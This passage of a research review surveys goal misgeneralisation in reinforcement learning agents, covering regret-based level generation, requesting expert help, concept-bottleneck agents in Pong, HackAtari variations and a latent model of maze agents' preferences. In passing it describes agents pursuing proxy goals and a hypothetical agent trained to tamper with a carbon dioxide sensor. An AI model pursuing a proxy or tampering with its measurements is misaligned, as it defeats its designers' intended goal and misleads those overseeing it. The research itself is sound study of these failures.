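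*ACCEL*, short for adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels, also makes copies of the levels it trains on and applies 12 small random edits to each copy. In the main experiments, these edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse or, in the third game, individual keys and chests. They could produce more distinguishing levels from existing ones, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

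Both adversarial methods need an estimate of regret, which depends on the best achievable return. The researchers compared two estimators. The *max-latest* estimator takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level and subtracts its current average. The *oracle-latest* estimator instead calculates the best return exactly, which means finding the shortest path for cheese and checking 21,600 possible orders of collection for keys and chests. Nobody can compute the best possible behaviour in a complicated environment, so the oracle stands in for a better estimator than anyone has in practice.

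### How rare distinguishing levels can be

With domain randomisation, agents pursued the wrong goal in "cheese in the corner" and "keys and chests" until about 10 per cent of training levels were distinguishing, compared with the 2 per cent that largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. In "cheese on a dish", about 1 per cent was enough. Below these thresholds, the agents were still capable. They did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

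The adversarial methods generally worked with much rarer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle worked in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Level replay with the max-latest estimator was generally the weakest of the adversarial methods.

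With the settings used in the two cheese games, each ACCEL run would produce about 1.6 million new levels if each of the 256 parallel games gets a new level every round. At the lowest share, only about 16 of them would be distinguishing. The edits never move the cheese, so in the corner game the agent would see cheese in at most about 16 places besides the corner, though with many different wall layouts. The agent also looked for cheese in other places, which is a modest extrapolation, similar to what Shah and colleagues saw when their agent collected coins outside the region it had trained on.

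The agents' extrapolation was imperfect. The researchers tested individual agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with more advanced methods or a larger share of distinguishing levels got the cheese in more positions, but some agents had blind spots, squares where they failed to get it. An average over many levels can hide these failures.

A variation on the corner game combined two restrictions that earlier experiments had tested separately. Few training levels distinguished the two goals, and in those levels the cheese was always within a region near the corner. In the test levels, it could be anywhere. Domain randomisation did badly for every size of region. The adversarial methods increased the share of distinguishing levels and in some cases prevented misgeneralisation.

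Adversarial training takes longer than domain randomisation for the same number of steps, because estimating regret requires extra play. In the two cheese games, an adversarial run took about 80 minutes and a run with domain randomisation about 40. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also extended domain randomisation to 1,500 million steps in the dish game. At a share of 0.1 per cent, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralising, but at lower shares it still did not match what most adversarial methods achieved in 200 million steps. The extra time for adversarial training was therefore worthwhile in this game, but this has not been tested in the other two.

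The dish game also provides rare direct evidence of simplicity bias. When the researchers recorded the dish on one map, as they did the cheese, every training method was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. When they recorded it on more maps, agents trained with domain randomisation became much more likely to pursue the dish, while the adversarial methods performed about equally well. The rewards were the same, so the proxy's prominence caused the change. The 1 per cent threshold for this game therefore reflects the choice to use six maps as well as the training method.

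### Why ACCEL fails in keys and chests

In keys and chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than plain domain randomisation. The estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved on a level as its estimate of the highest achievable return. The difference between the two matters most on levels the agent has never played well.

Suppose that in one distinguishing level the mouse spends its time collecting keys, averages a return of 1, and has never opened more than one chest. Ignoring discounting, the best possible return is 3, so the true regret is 2. But the estimated regret is zero, because the best return on record is also 1. In an ordinary level with ten chests, the mouse averages 2 and once opened all three chests that its keys allowed, so the estimated regret is 1. The adversary therefore keeps the ordinary level and discards the one that would have corrected the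 agent's goal.

Distinguishing levels contain only three chests, so high returns by luck are less likely in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this biases the estimates, and that the bias affects ACCEL more than level replay because ACCEL's greater flexibility lets it follow a bad estimate further. The failure disappears with the oracle, which is good evidence that the estimate causes it.

The same weakness could matter more for capable agents. The max-latest estimator detects a wrong goal only if the agent sometimes achieves the right one by accident. A mouse that wanders on its way to the corner will occasionally bump into the cheese and record a high score. A more efficient mouse would do this less often, so its misgeneralisation could be harder to detect.

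*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found that existing approximations of regret fail to identify challenging levels. It proposes another, maximised negative advantage, which outperformed the older ones, especially when combined with a new way of generating levels. The experiments tested agents' skill in new environments, so it is still unknown whether this estimator would have prevented ACCEL's failure in keys and chests.

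*Learnability* is an alternative to regret that favours levels an agent solves sometimes but not reliably. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses it because calculating exact regret requires knowing the optimal policy. For goal misgeneralisation, learnability looks no safer than max-latest, since an agent that always runs past the cheese never solves the level, so the level has zero learnability.

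The method for training language models to reason in *Frontier Learning* (2026) has a similar weakness. The model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and succeeds $s$ times. The regret is $1 - s/n$ if it has succeeded at least once and zero otherwise. With one success in eight attempts the regret is 0.875, but with none it is zero, the same as for an impossible problem. This makes sense for training, because a problem with no successes provides no learning signal. But a model that tried the same wrong shortcut on every problem would never train on the problems where the shortcut fails.

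As of October 2026, there is no known repeat of the goal misgeneralisation experiments that uses these newer measures or an environment much richer than the grids.

### A correct reward where it matters most

All of these results assume that the reward function still rewards the agent for reaching the cheese in levels where the cheese has moved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and concede that reward functions may well be wrong in such corner cases. The assumption is safe in a maze. In other environments, a designer who never imagined a situation where the two goals differ has probably not checked what the reward function does there either.

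If the reward is wrong, the method could train the agent to pursue the wrong goal. Franklin and colleagues describe a system that is rewarded for low carbon dioxide readings. In most situations it can lower the readings only by lowering emissions, but in a few it can reach the sensor and tamper with it. In those few, an agent that leaves the sensor alone falls far short of the best *measured* return, so a regret-maximising adversary would select them and train the agent to tamper. In ordinary training, the agent might meet them too rarely to learn to do this. The second theorem would still hold, but for the goal of lowering the readings rather than the emissions.

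For some goals, no better reward function is available. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) considers an AI system that people train to answer questions honestly, including questions about things people cannot observe. Honest answers match the answers people would judge true wherever people judge correctly. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about the system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the training feedback is correct. The levels that would separate honesty from giving answers people judge true are those where people judge wrongly, and there they would reward the wrong answer. Searching better for these levels would not help, because finding one only adds misleading feedback.

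Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that minimax regret will work better as systems become more capable, because a more capable system can also serve as a stronger adversary. Such an adversary would plausibly be better at finding rare levels, and perhaps at estimating the best achievable return. But capability alone does not correct errors in the reward, and a stronger adversary would exploit them more thoroughly.

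Regret also measures distance from the best outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* argues that this cannot distinguish a suboptimal result from a catastrophe, and proposes comparing the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. In the grid games, the mouse cannot do worse than this baseline, because the lowest return is zero. Where agents can do harm, however, an adversary that uses regret might rank a level where the agent misses a benefit of 10 above one where it causes a loss of 5. Keeping regret below a small bound would limit both missed benefits and losses, but current methods do not achieve this reliably.

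### Levels the adversary cannot reach

The search also needs to be able to draw at least one distinguishing level or create one by editing. When the training mix contained none, the adversarial methods in the main experiments could do neither, so they misgeneralised as domain randomisation did. In a further experiment, the final edit of each copy could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL then filled its store with distinguishing levels even though the training mix had none, and this could prevent misgeneralisation.

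The result is encouraging, but whoever wrote that edit already knew that the cheese could move. Designers have to decide which features of a level can vary, and the adversary cannot change the ones they treat as fixed. Still, designers have less to foresee than Shah and colleagues feared. They need a simulator broad enough to contain the situations that matter, but they do not have to know which of those situations separate two goals or how often to include them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to physics simulators and learned world models as ways to get that breadth.

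If every reachable level is non-distinguishing, an agent that optimally pursues the proxy has no regret in any of them for the adversary to find. The agent would then need another source of information after deployment, such as an expert it can ask.

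## Expert help, named concepts and task descriptions

An agent that has learned the wrong goal could still behave well if it asked for help before acting on that goal. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained a weak agent with the coin always at the wall, so it ran past coins placed elsewhere, and a second agent with the coin in random places, to stand in for a human expert.

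The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At every time step it could ask the expert to choose its action, but it did not learn from this help. Trinh and colleagues set no penalty for asking, because the right penalty would vary too much between applications. Instead, they compared how often the agent got the coin under each method when all methods asked for help on the same share of time steps.

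### Asking after the mistake

The first signals came from the probabilities that the agent gave to its possible actions. Trinh and colleagues tried the highest probability, the probability of the action the agent had picked, the raw network outputs behind each of these two, and the entropy

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \ln p(a),$$

which is zero when the agent is certain of one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The agent asked when its confidence fell below a threshold based on its confidence in the training levels. For example, it might ask whenever its highest probability was lower than on 80 per cent of training steps.

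With all five signals, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked rarely, and no signal was clearly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked when it came to the coin. It was confident while it made its mistake and mostly asked afterwards, at the right-hand wall.

The timing makes sense because these signals measure uncertainty about the next action, not about the goal. A coin halfway along the level doesn't change what an agent should do if its goal is to go right. At the wall, however, the agent is in a situation it never met in training, because in training the coin was always there and reaching it ended the level.

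With a threshold at the 20th percentile of training confidence, the agent asked for help on close to 20 per cent of test steps, and other percentiles matched just as closely. Overall, the agent was therefore about as confident with displaced coins as it had been in training. An agent with two candidate goals, like ACE, could ask for help whenever the goals require different actions, but an agent with a single policy has no such conflict to use as a signal.

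Trinh and colleagues next looked for unusual observations instead of actions the agent was unsure about. They used Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign that an input is new. The method barely beat the action signals when applied to the raw screen, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did clearly better on the features in the weak agent's last hidden layer.

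Neither approach beat asking at random, with the same probability at every step. Random requests clearly outperformed the action signals and did about as well as the observation signals. A short calculation suggests why. If the agent asks with probability $p$ at each step and the coin is within easy reach for $w$ steps, the chance of at least one request in that time is

$$1 - (1-p)^w.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $w = 10$, this is 89 per cent. The chance of success is lower, because one expert action may not be enough to collect the coin. But an agent that saves its requests for the wall gets no guidance near the coin. Late help is also less efficient, because the expert has to walk the character back and the weak agent heads right again whenever it stops asking.

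### Whether the network registers the coin

To estimate what well-timed requests for help can achieve, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two coordinators to decide when to let the expert act. They trained both directly on the test levels, with the expert available. This is unrealistic as a method, because it uses situations the agent is supposed to be unprepared for. Both coordinators did far better than every other method.

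One coordinator received the screen image and called the expert on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the features in the weak agent's last hidden layer. It called the expert on 6.1 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4 per cent when it was not, mostly near ledges. Coins often lie on ledges in these levels, so an expert who takes over there will often land on a coin.

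Trinh and colleagues suggest that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin at all. If so, no signal computed from those features could show that the coin has been moved. The evidence is indirect, though. Once a coordinator has learned a good rule about ledges, training puts little pressure on it to find a faint trace of the coin, and earlier layers of the network might contain one. Langosco and colleagues' similar agent seemed to have a weak tendency to go for the coin, which would require some trace of it somewhere in the network. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier on each layer to predict whether a coin is on the screen.

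Both coordinators also beat the expert playing alone, so the expert was far from perfect and the weak agent must have been better at parts of the game. Some of the benefit from asking for help could therefore come from combining the two players' skills at jumping and dodging. Trinh and colleagues did not separate this from the benefit of correcting the goal.

### A price for each request

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) turns the problem into a benchmark called YRC-Bench, named for the choice between yielding and requesting control. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether to let a novice act, which has mastered the training tasks, or an expert, which has mastered different test tasks. The policy must be developed without access to the expert or the test tasks.

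On each step where the expert acts, the reward is

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar{R}.$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average reward per step that the expert earns alone on the test tasks, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for using the expert's help. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, so $\bar{R}$ is 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, an agent that leaves every step to the expert earns 5 points after the penalty, while one that asks for help on only 20 steps and still earns the 10 points keeps 9. At $\alpha = 1$, an agent that leaves every step to the expert earns nothing. The benchmark measures the average return at several values of $\alpha$ and uses the area under the resulting curve as the score.

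Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 Procgen games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, with a tuned frequency, again did surprisingly well. Confidence signals did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun test.

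Confidence signals worked well in LavaGap, a maze where stepping into lava is fatal. The novice was confident along most of the route and unsure near the lava, so it could ask for help before making a mistake. It had learned about lava in training, whereas the CoinRun agent had never lost anything by passing a coin.

YRC-Bench therefore tests for missing skill more than for wrong goals. Its CoinRun test makes the levels harder instead of moving the coin, and its robot tasks give objects new shapes and colours. The procedure for tuning thresholds also assumes a lack of skill. Because no expert is available in training, Danesh and colleagues use the novice in place of the expert and an undertrained version of it in place of the novice, both on the training tasks. This worked well in most environments. But in training levels with the coin at the wall, the undertrained agent would make clumsy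 mistakes and neither agent would have a reason to stop for a displaced coin, so thresholds tuned this way would be suited to detecting clumsiness.

An expert that knows the intended goal at the time supplies the concept the agent is missing. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, the expert knew the goal because only it had been trained with the correct reward for displaced coins. Requesting help at random has an advantage here because nobody has to foresee which features will stop occurring together. However, the expert must keep supervising a large share of the steps for as long as the agent is in use.

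An agent that does learn from its helper can acquire a new proxy. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit marked locations in the right order, sometimes accompanied by a bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. They then introduced a bot that visited the locations in the worst possible order. Following this bot was wrong, although it looked the same as the behaviour that training had rewarded.

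### The Pong agent that watches the wrong paddle

Designers can also restrict in advance what an agent's decisions depend on. A *concept bottleneck* reduces the input to a list of features that people can name, and the rest of the model receives only that list. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduced agents of this kind, called SCoBots, for Atari video games.

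A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and colour. It then computes relations that people have defined, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations using PPO. Finally, an algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, a set of rules that a person can read. In Skiing, one rule is to steer right when the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

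In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and each side scores when the other misses. The tree for this game showed for the first time that the SCoBot chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

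To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing. They report scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human's score:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

In ordinary Pong, the SCoBot averaged 17.2 points and a standard deep network 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a human and −20.7 for random play. On a scale where random play is 0 and the human is 100, the SCoBot scored 107 and the deep network 105. With the opponent hidden, both fell to the level of random play. The deep network had no readable rules, but it evidently relied on the same shortcut as the SCoBot.

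Attribution maps of the deep network had shown no sign of a problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent playing sensibly.

Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, but the hidden-opponent test doesn't fit the definition of goal misgeneralisation very well. An agent that plays no better than chance isn't competently pursuing anything, and it may have kept the goal of returning the ball but lost its only way to locate the ball. A second variation, in which the opponent stays still after hitting the ball, is more informative. Everything remains visible, so an agent whose goal was to line up with the other paddle could do so skilfully and miss the ball. To tell this behaviour from confusion, researchers would have to count how often the paddles line up.

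### Removing a concept

To fix the Pong agent, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent's paddle from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It could then play with the opponent visible or hidden. The scores below are for the ordinary games. "Guided" means that people removed features, added rewards or both.

| Game | Main guidance | Deep network | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
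| Pong | Removed the opponent's paddle | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Kangaroo | Added a reward for approaching the joey | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Skiing | Added rewards for speed and nearing the flags | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Boxing | Removed past positions and most relations | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |

In Pong, the score hardly changed, so nobody could have told from ordinary games which agent followed the ball. In Kangaroo, the mother kangaroo is supposed to rescue her joey, but the game gives more points for punching monkeys, so its reward doesn't match the story's goal. The additional reward led the guided agent to complete the level. In Boxing, removing features made the guided agent score much lower than the unguided one, so features that people consider unimportant may still be useful.

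The main strength of this method is that it can expose an ambiguity no designer foresaw. Delfosse and colleagues did not suspect the opponent's paddle until they read the tree. But both the paddle and the ball had to be on the designer's list already. If the list for CoinRun left out the coin, the tree could show a rule for running right, but pruning could not produce a rule for collecting coins. In these experiments, a program read the objects from the game's memory almost without error. Delfosse and colleagues also tested the agents with simulated detection errors, and performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo.

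*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaces the program that reads objects from memory with a component that learns to find them without labels. This reduces the designers' work, but someone still has to recognise what the component has found and decide whether it should matter. Delfosse and colleagues warn that concepts learned without supervision may not match human ones.

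Pruning would also be harder in CoinRun than in Pong. The Pong agent doesn't need the concept of its opponent's paddle, so that concept can be removed. But a CoinRun agent that has learned to press right needs hardly any concept of its surroundings, so deleting the end wall from the list of concepts would not change its behavior. A mouse that heads for the corner of a maze relies on its own position, which it also needs to reach the cheese.

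### Easier games and lower scores

The altered Pong games belong to a wider collection. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games, and by 2025 the collection had grown to more than 224 variations on over 33 games. The games' source code isn't public, so the variations overwrite values in the console's memory while the game runs.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) uses the collection to test agents on changes that should make a game easier or leave it equally hard. For example, all the cars stop in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, and the monkeys and falling coconuts disappear in Kangaroo. When a game has become easier, added difficulty can't explain a drop in the agent's score.

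They measured the change in score as

$$\frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|},$$

where $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ the score of random play in the same version of the game. Subtracting $R$ prevents an easier game from making an agent look more skilful than it is. A value of −100 per cent means that the agent does no better than random play.

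The tests covered six ordinary deep agents and several that work with lists of objects, on 32 variations of 17 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games chosen for a comparison with people. SCoBots lost less than 30 per cent in nine of the 15. Changes of colour had little effect on the agents that used object lists, but most changes to the gameplay still hurt their performance.

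Individual games show how unpredictable the failures are. The table gives raw scores for the ordinary version of the maze game Amidar and for two variations, one that changes the player's figure to a paint roller and one that changes the enemies to pigs.

| Agent | Ordinary game | Paint roller | Pigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 867 | 71 | 480 |
| PPO | 1,052 | 271 | 1,313 |
| IMPALA | 1,215 | 205 | 1,122 |
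| i-DQN | 666 | 529 | 70 |
| MDQN | 1,481 | 160 | 708 |

PPO did badly with the paint roller and well with the pigs, while i-DQN did the opposite. The two agents had learned the same game from the same reward but depended on different details of it, so a designer who tested only one variation would have missed one agent's failure.

Raw scores are not always comparable between versions. In a variation of Asterix, IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218, while DQN's fell from 10,212 to 3,812. IMPALA's large rise suggests that the variation also changes how many points are available. The formula divides by the old score, which does not correct for this.

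For comparison, about 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in BankHeist and more clearly in MsPacman, where the maze changed. This supports the claim that most of the variations are no harder for people. The test is less fair as a comparison of people with agents, because people could keep learning while they played the variation, while the agents' networks were fixed.

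Blüml and colleagues infer from the drops in score that the agents select the right actions for the wrong reasons. The evidence supports this well for Pong, where the shortcut is known. In other games, a low score shows only that the agent depended on something that changed. The agent may have pursued another goal or simply stopped functioning, and the tests did not count these outcomes separately, as Langosco and colleagues' tests in CoinRun did.

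The tests can reveal an agent's reliance on a feature only if some variation changes that feature, so whoever writes the variations determines which dependencies can be found. The adversary in minimax regret training has a similar limit because it can only use levels its designers made possible.

### Describing the task in words

The name of a goal contains information that a score does not. Anyone who hears "get the cheese" knows that the corner of the maze is irrelevant. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried to pass this information to an agent through the language model GPT-4 Turbo.

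They used Langosco and colleagues' maze, with the cheese placed within a region at the upper right corner. After 50 million training steps, they paused training, gave GPT-4 text versions of 300 mazes with the routes the mouse had taken, and asked how the mouse's goal might fail to carry over to other settings. In 80 per cent of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the training mazes did not distinguish the cheese from its location.

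The researchers then let the mouse loose in mazes with the cheese anywhere, without training it there, and recorded 158 routes. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of routes and chose the better one in each. It saw every pair in both orders, because it tended to favour whichever came second. From these choices, Nait El Barj and Sautory trained a reward model $\mathcal{R}$, which gives each step of a route a score. The predicted probability that route 1 is better than route 2 is

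$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}},$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the total scores of the two routes. If route 1 scores two points more, the model predicts with 88 per cent probability that GPT-4 will prefer it. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match GPT-4's choices as well as possible.

The mouse finished its 75 million steps of training with this learned reward in place of the game's. For seven sizes of the cheese region, it earned more in test mazes than a mouse that had used the game's reward throughout, and for three it earned about the same. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner.

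The argument from identical rewards explains this last result. The mouse resumed its training in the original mazes, where the corner always contained the cheese, so a reward model that had learned to penalise trips to an empty corner never applied that penalty. ACE avoided this problem by training in the new levels with its chosen reward. Nait El Barj and Sautory had mazes with the cheese elsewhere and could have done the same.

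The researchers also gave GPT-4 the missing concept in their prompt, which said that the mouse should get to the cheese and be able to do so in other environments. GPT-4 then applied the concept to 1,800 comparisons that people would otherwise have had to make. If the prompt had asked for a mouse that does well in its training mazes, GPT-4 would have had no grounds for preferring the cheese to the corner.

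The division of labour is still useful, because judging a route is easier than finding one. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77 per cent of 100 examples, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It solved only 10 per cent of 50 mazes, and the ones it solved all needed three moves or fewer. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well do better at both tasks.

Agents can also take instructions directly, but they must then extend an instruction's meaning correctly. *STEVE-1* (2023) presents a Minecraft agent that follows text or video prompts. Given a video of someone punching a cow, the agent sometimes ran to the nearest animal of another kind and punched that. Reading "cow" as "animal" is a mistake if a cow is nearby, although it helps if there is none. When asked to look up and punch a tree, a version trained on less data often punched the air, while a version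 trained on more data first walked to a tree. These are observations of single behaviours rather than measured rates, but they suggest that an instruction can splinter in the same way as a reward.

A language model may be more valuable for listing ambiguities than for settling them. In one example, GPT-4 gave eight ways the mouse's training might fail to generalise, including moving walls, new starting points, fake cheeses and a change in the cheese's location. Nait El Barj and Sautory knew from Langosco and colleagues' work that the location was the problem, so they pursued only that one. Designers without this knowledge would have to test all eight, or examine the network to find out which features its behaviour depends on.

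## Predicting which features a maze agent will pursue

Checking every ambiguity on a long list is slow, so it would help designers to know in advance which feature an agent is likely to follow. Simplicity is one guide. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, suggests that a simple goal constrains fewer of a network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce that goal and training is more likely to reach one of them. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

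In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied both goal features and the order of training. They trained agents on one goal or on two in succession, measured what the agents pursued in unfamiliar mazes, and tried to predict the results from the training history alone.

### Coloured shapes and two-stage training

The agent moves through an 8-by-8 maze to reach an object with one colour and one shape, such as a red cross. It earns 1 point for reaching the object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for each earlier step. The rewards fit the goals "get crosses", "get red things" and "get red crosses" equally well.

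Three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) give 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave them 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. They studied successive stages because developers also train language models that way. For a second analysis they added 190 agents, for a total of 298. Many of the added agents had trained with a *distractor*, a second object that gives no reward.

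In testing, each maze contained two objects. Brown and Young counted how often the agent reached each object first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. They included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which no agent had trained to reach. The 24 test objects form 276 pairs, and every agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

### Consistent preferences

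An agent trained to reach one object has no obvious reason to choose consistently between two others. It could prefer rings to crosses, crosses to diamonds and diamonds to rings. To check for this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted probability that the agent picks $A$ is

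$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

An agent should pick a feature with a 200-point lead over another 76 per cent of the time, and one with a 400-point lead 91 per cent of the time. Leads add up, so an agent that picks $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$ 76 per cent of the time should pick $A$ over $C$ 91 per cent of the time.

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object it would reach more often in the remaining pairs. Averaged over the larger set of agents and leaving out near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

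So the agents had fairly stable preferences among objects they had never had to choose between. A simple attraction to certain patterns of pixels would also produce consistent scores, so this doesn't show that the agents plan. The preferences are relative. Brown and Young also scored "no object", and the objects scored below it on average, so a typical agent did not pursue most of the objects it met.

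### Which features carry over

Shape usually outweighed colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. Across all the single-stage agents, the cross shape had the strongest influence and black the weakest. The maze walls are also black, which probably makes that colour a poor guide to the goal. One exception was the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

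A second stage of training did not remove the preferences an agent learned in the first. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it also valued crosses. The second-stage mazes contained no blue objects or diamonds, so the agent lost no reward by remaining attracted to them. The other two-stage agents showed the same pattern of preferences.

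When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and barely learned to value the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The learning curves suggest why. Many agents did badly for a while after the goal changed, but some did not, because they already pursued a feature of the new goal. An agent that heads for anything red will also find the red cross, so it has little left to learn from the reward.

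An animal that has learned to expect food after a light will learn little about a sound that later accompanies the light. Psychologists call this *blocking*. Similarly, further training can entrench an agent's proxy goal if the proxy still works in the new training levels.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's predictive model, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten *latent variables*, as many as there are colours and shapes. It simulates how training would change these variables and uses the resulting values to predict the agent's choices.

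Let $\phi$ be a list of ten entries that are 1 for the features an object has and 0 for the rest, and let $w$ be the list of latent variables. The *saliency matrix* $S$ is a table of numbers that controls how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects another. The value of an object is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w.$$

With objects $a$ and $b$ in the maze, the agent reaches $a$ first with probability

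$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

Simulated training increases the probability of reaching the goal object $g$. It also gives a bonus for randomness, weighted by a number $\tau$, which stops the goal's value from growing forever. Without a distractor, each step changes the latent variables in proportion to

$$(1 - \tau v_g)\,\sigma(v_g)\,(1 - \sigma(v_g))\, S^{T}\phi_g, \qquad \sigma(v) = \frac{e^v}{1+e^v}.$$

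Everything before $S^T\phi_g$ is a single number, so training moves $w$ along one fixed line and stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. The settings of $w$ that give the goal this target value form a plane (strictly a hyperplane, since there are ten dimensions), and the line meets it at a right angle. Training to completion therefore projects $w$ onto the nearest point of the plane:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v_g}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi_g.$$

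A second stage starts from this point and projects it onto the plane for the second goal.

Suppose every shape has a saliency of 2, every colour has a saliency of 1, and features do not affect one another. The target value is 5 and the latent variables start at zero. For a red cross, $S^T\phi_g$ has a 1 for red and a 2 for cross, so its squared length is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. The goal's value must also rise by 5, so the latent variables become 1 for red and 2 for cross. Multiplying by the saliencies again gives red a value of 1 and cross a value of 4. The red cross is therefore worth 5, a cross of another colour is worth 4, and a red object of another shape is worth 1.

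The agent values cross four times as much as red, although cross is only twice as salient, because saliency scales both how far training moves the latent variable and how strongly that variable affects behaviour. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, this agent would reach the cross first 94 per cent of the time.

The same rule gives the results of a second stage:

| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Diamond |
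|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black diamond | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.8 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0 |

If an agent first trains on a red cross, later training on a black diamond leaves the values of red and cross unchanged, so the agent still values the first goal. If the second goal is a red diamond instead, diamond ends up with a value of 3.2 rather than 4, because red already supplies part of the target value. The agent would therefore still prefer a blue cross to a blue diamond, even though it trained on the red diamond last. This blocking effect is strongest when the goals share their more salient feature. Training on a black cross after a red cross gives black a value of only 0.2, compared with 1 if the black cross had been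 the first goal.

A distractor changes the direction of training because the simulation also lowers the value of the distractor's features. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a blue cross, the first step in this example raises the value of cross only twice as much as the value of red, instead of four times as much. Both objects are crosses, so shape no longer helps the agent tell them apart. Mazes like this work much like displaced coins in CoinRun.

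### Fitted saliencies

Brown and Young fitted the saliency matrix, $\tau$ and the starting value so that the simulated preferences matched the observed ones as closely as possible. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, which makes the target value about 1.4. If the goal were the only object in the maze, the agent would then reach it about 81 per cent of the time.

The fitted strengths of the features that appeared in training goals, with the square already taken, were:

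| Shape | Strength | Colour | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 | Blue | 4.8 |
| Ring | 6.1 | Red | 4.5 |
| Plus | 6.1 | Black | 1.6 |
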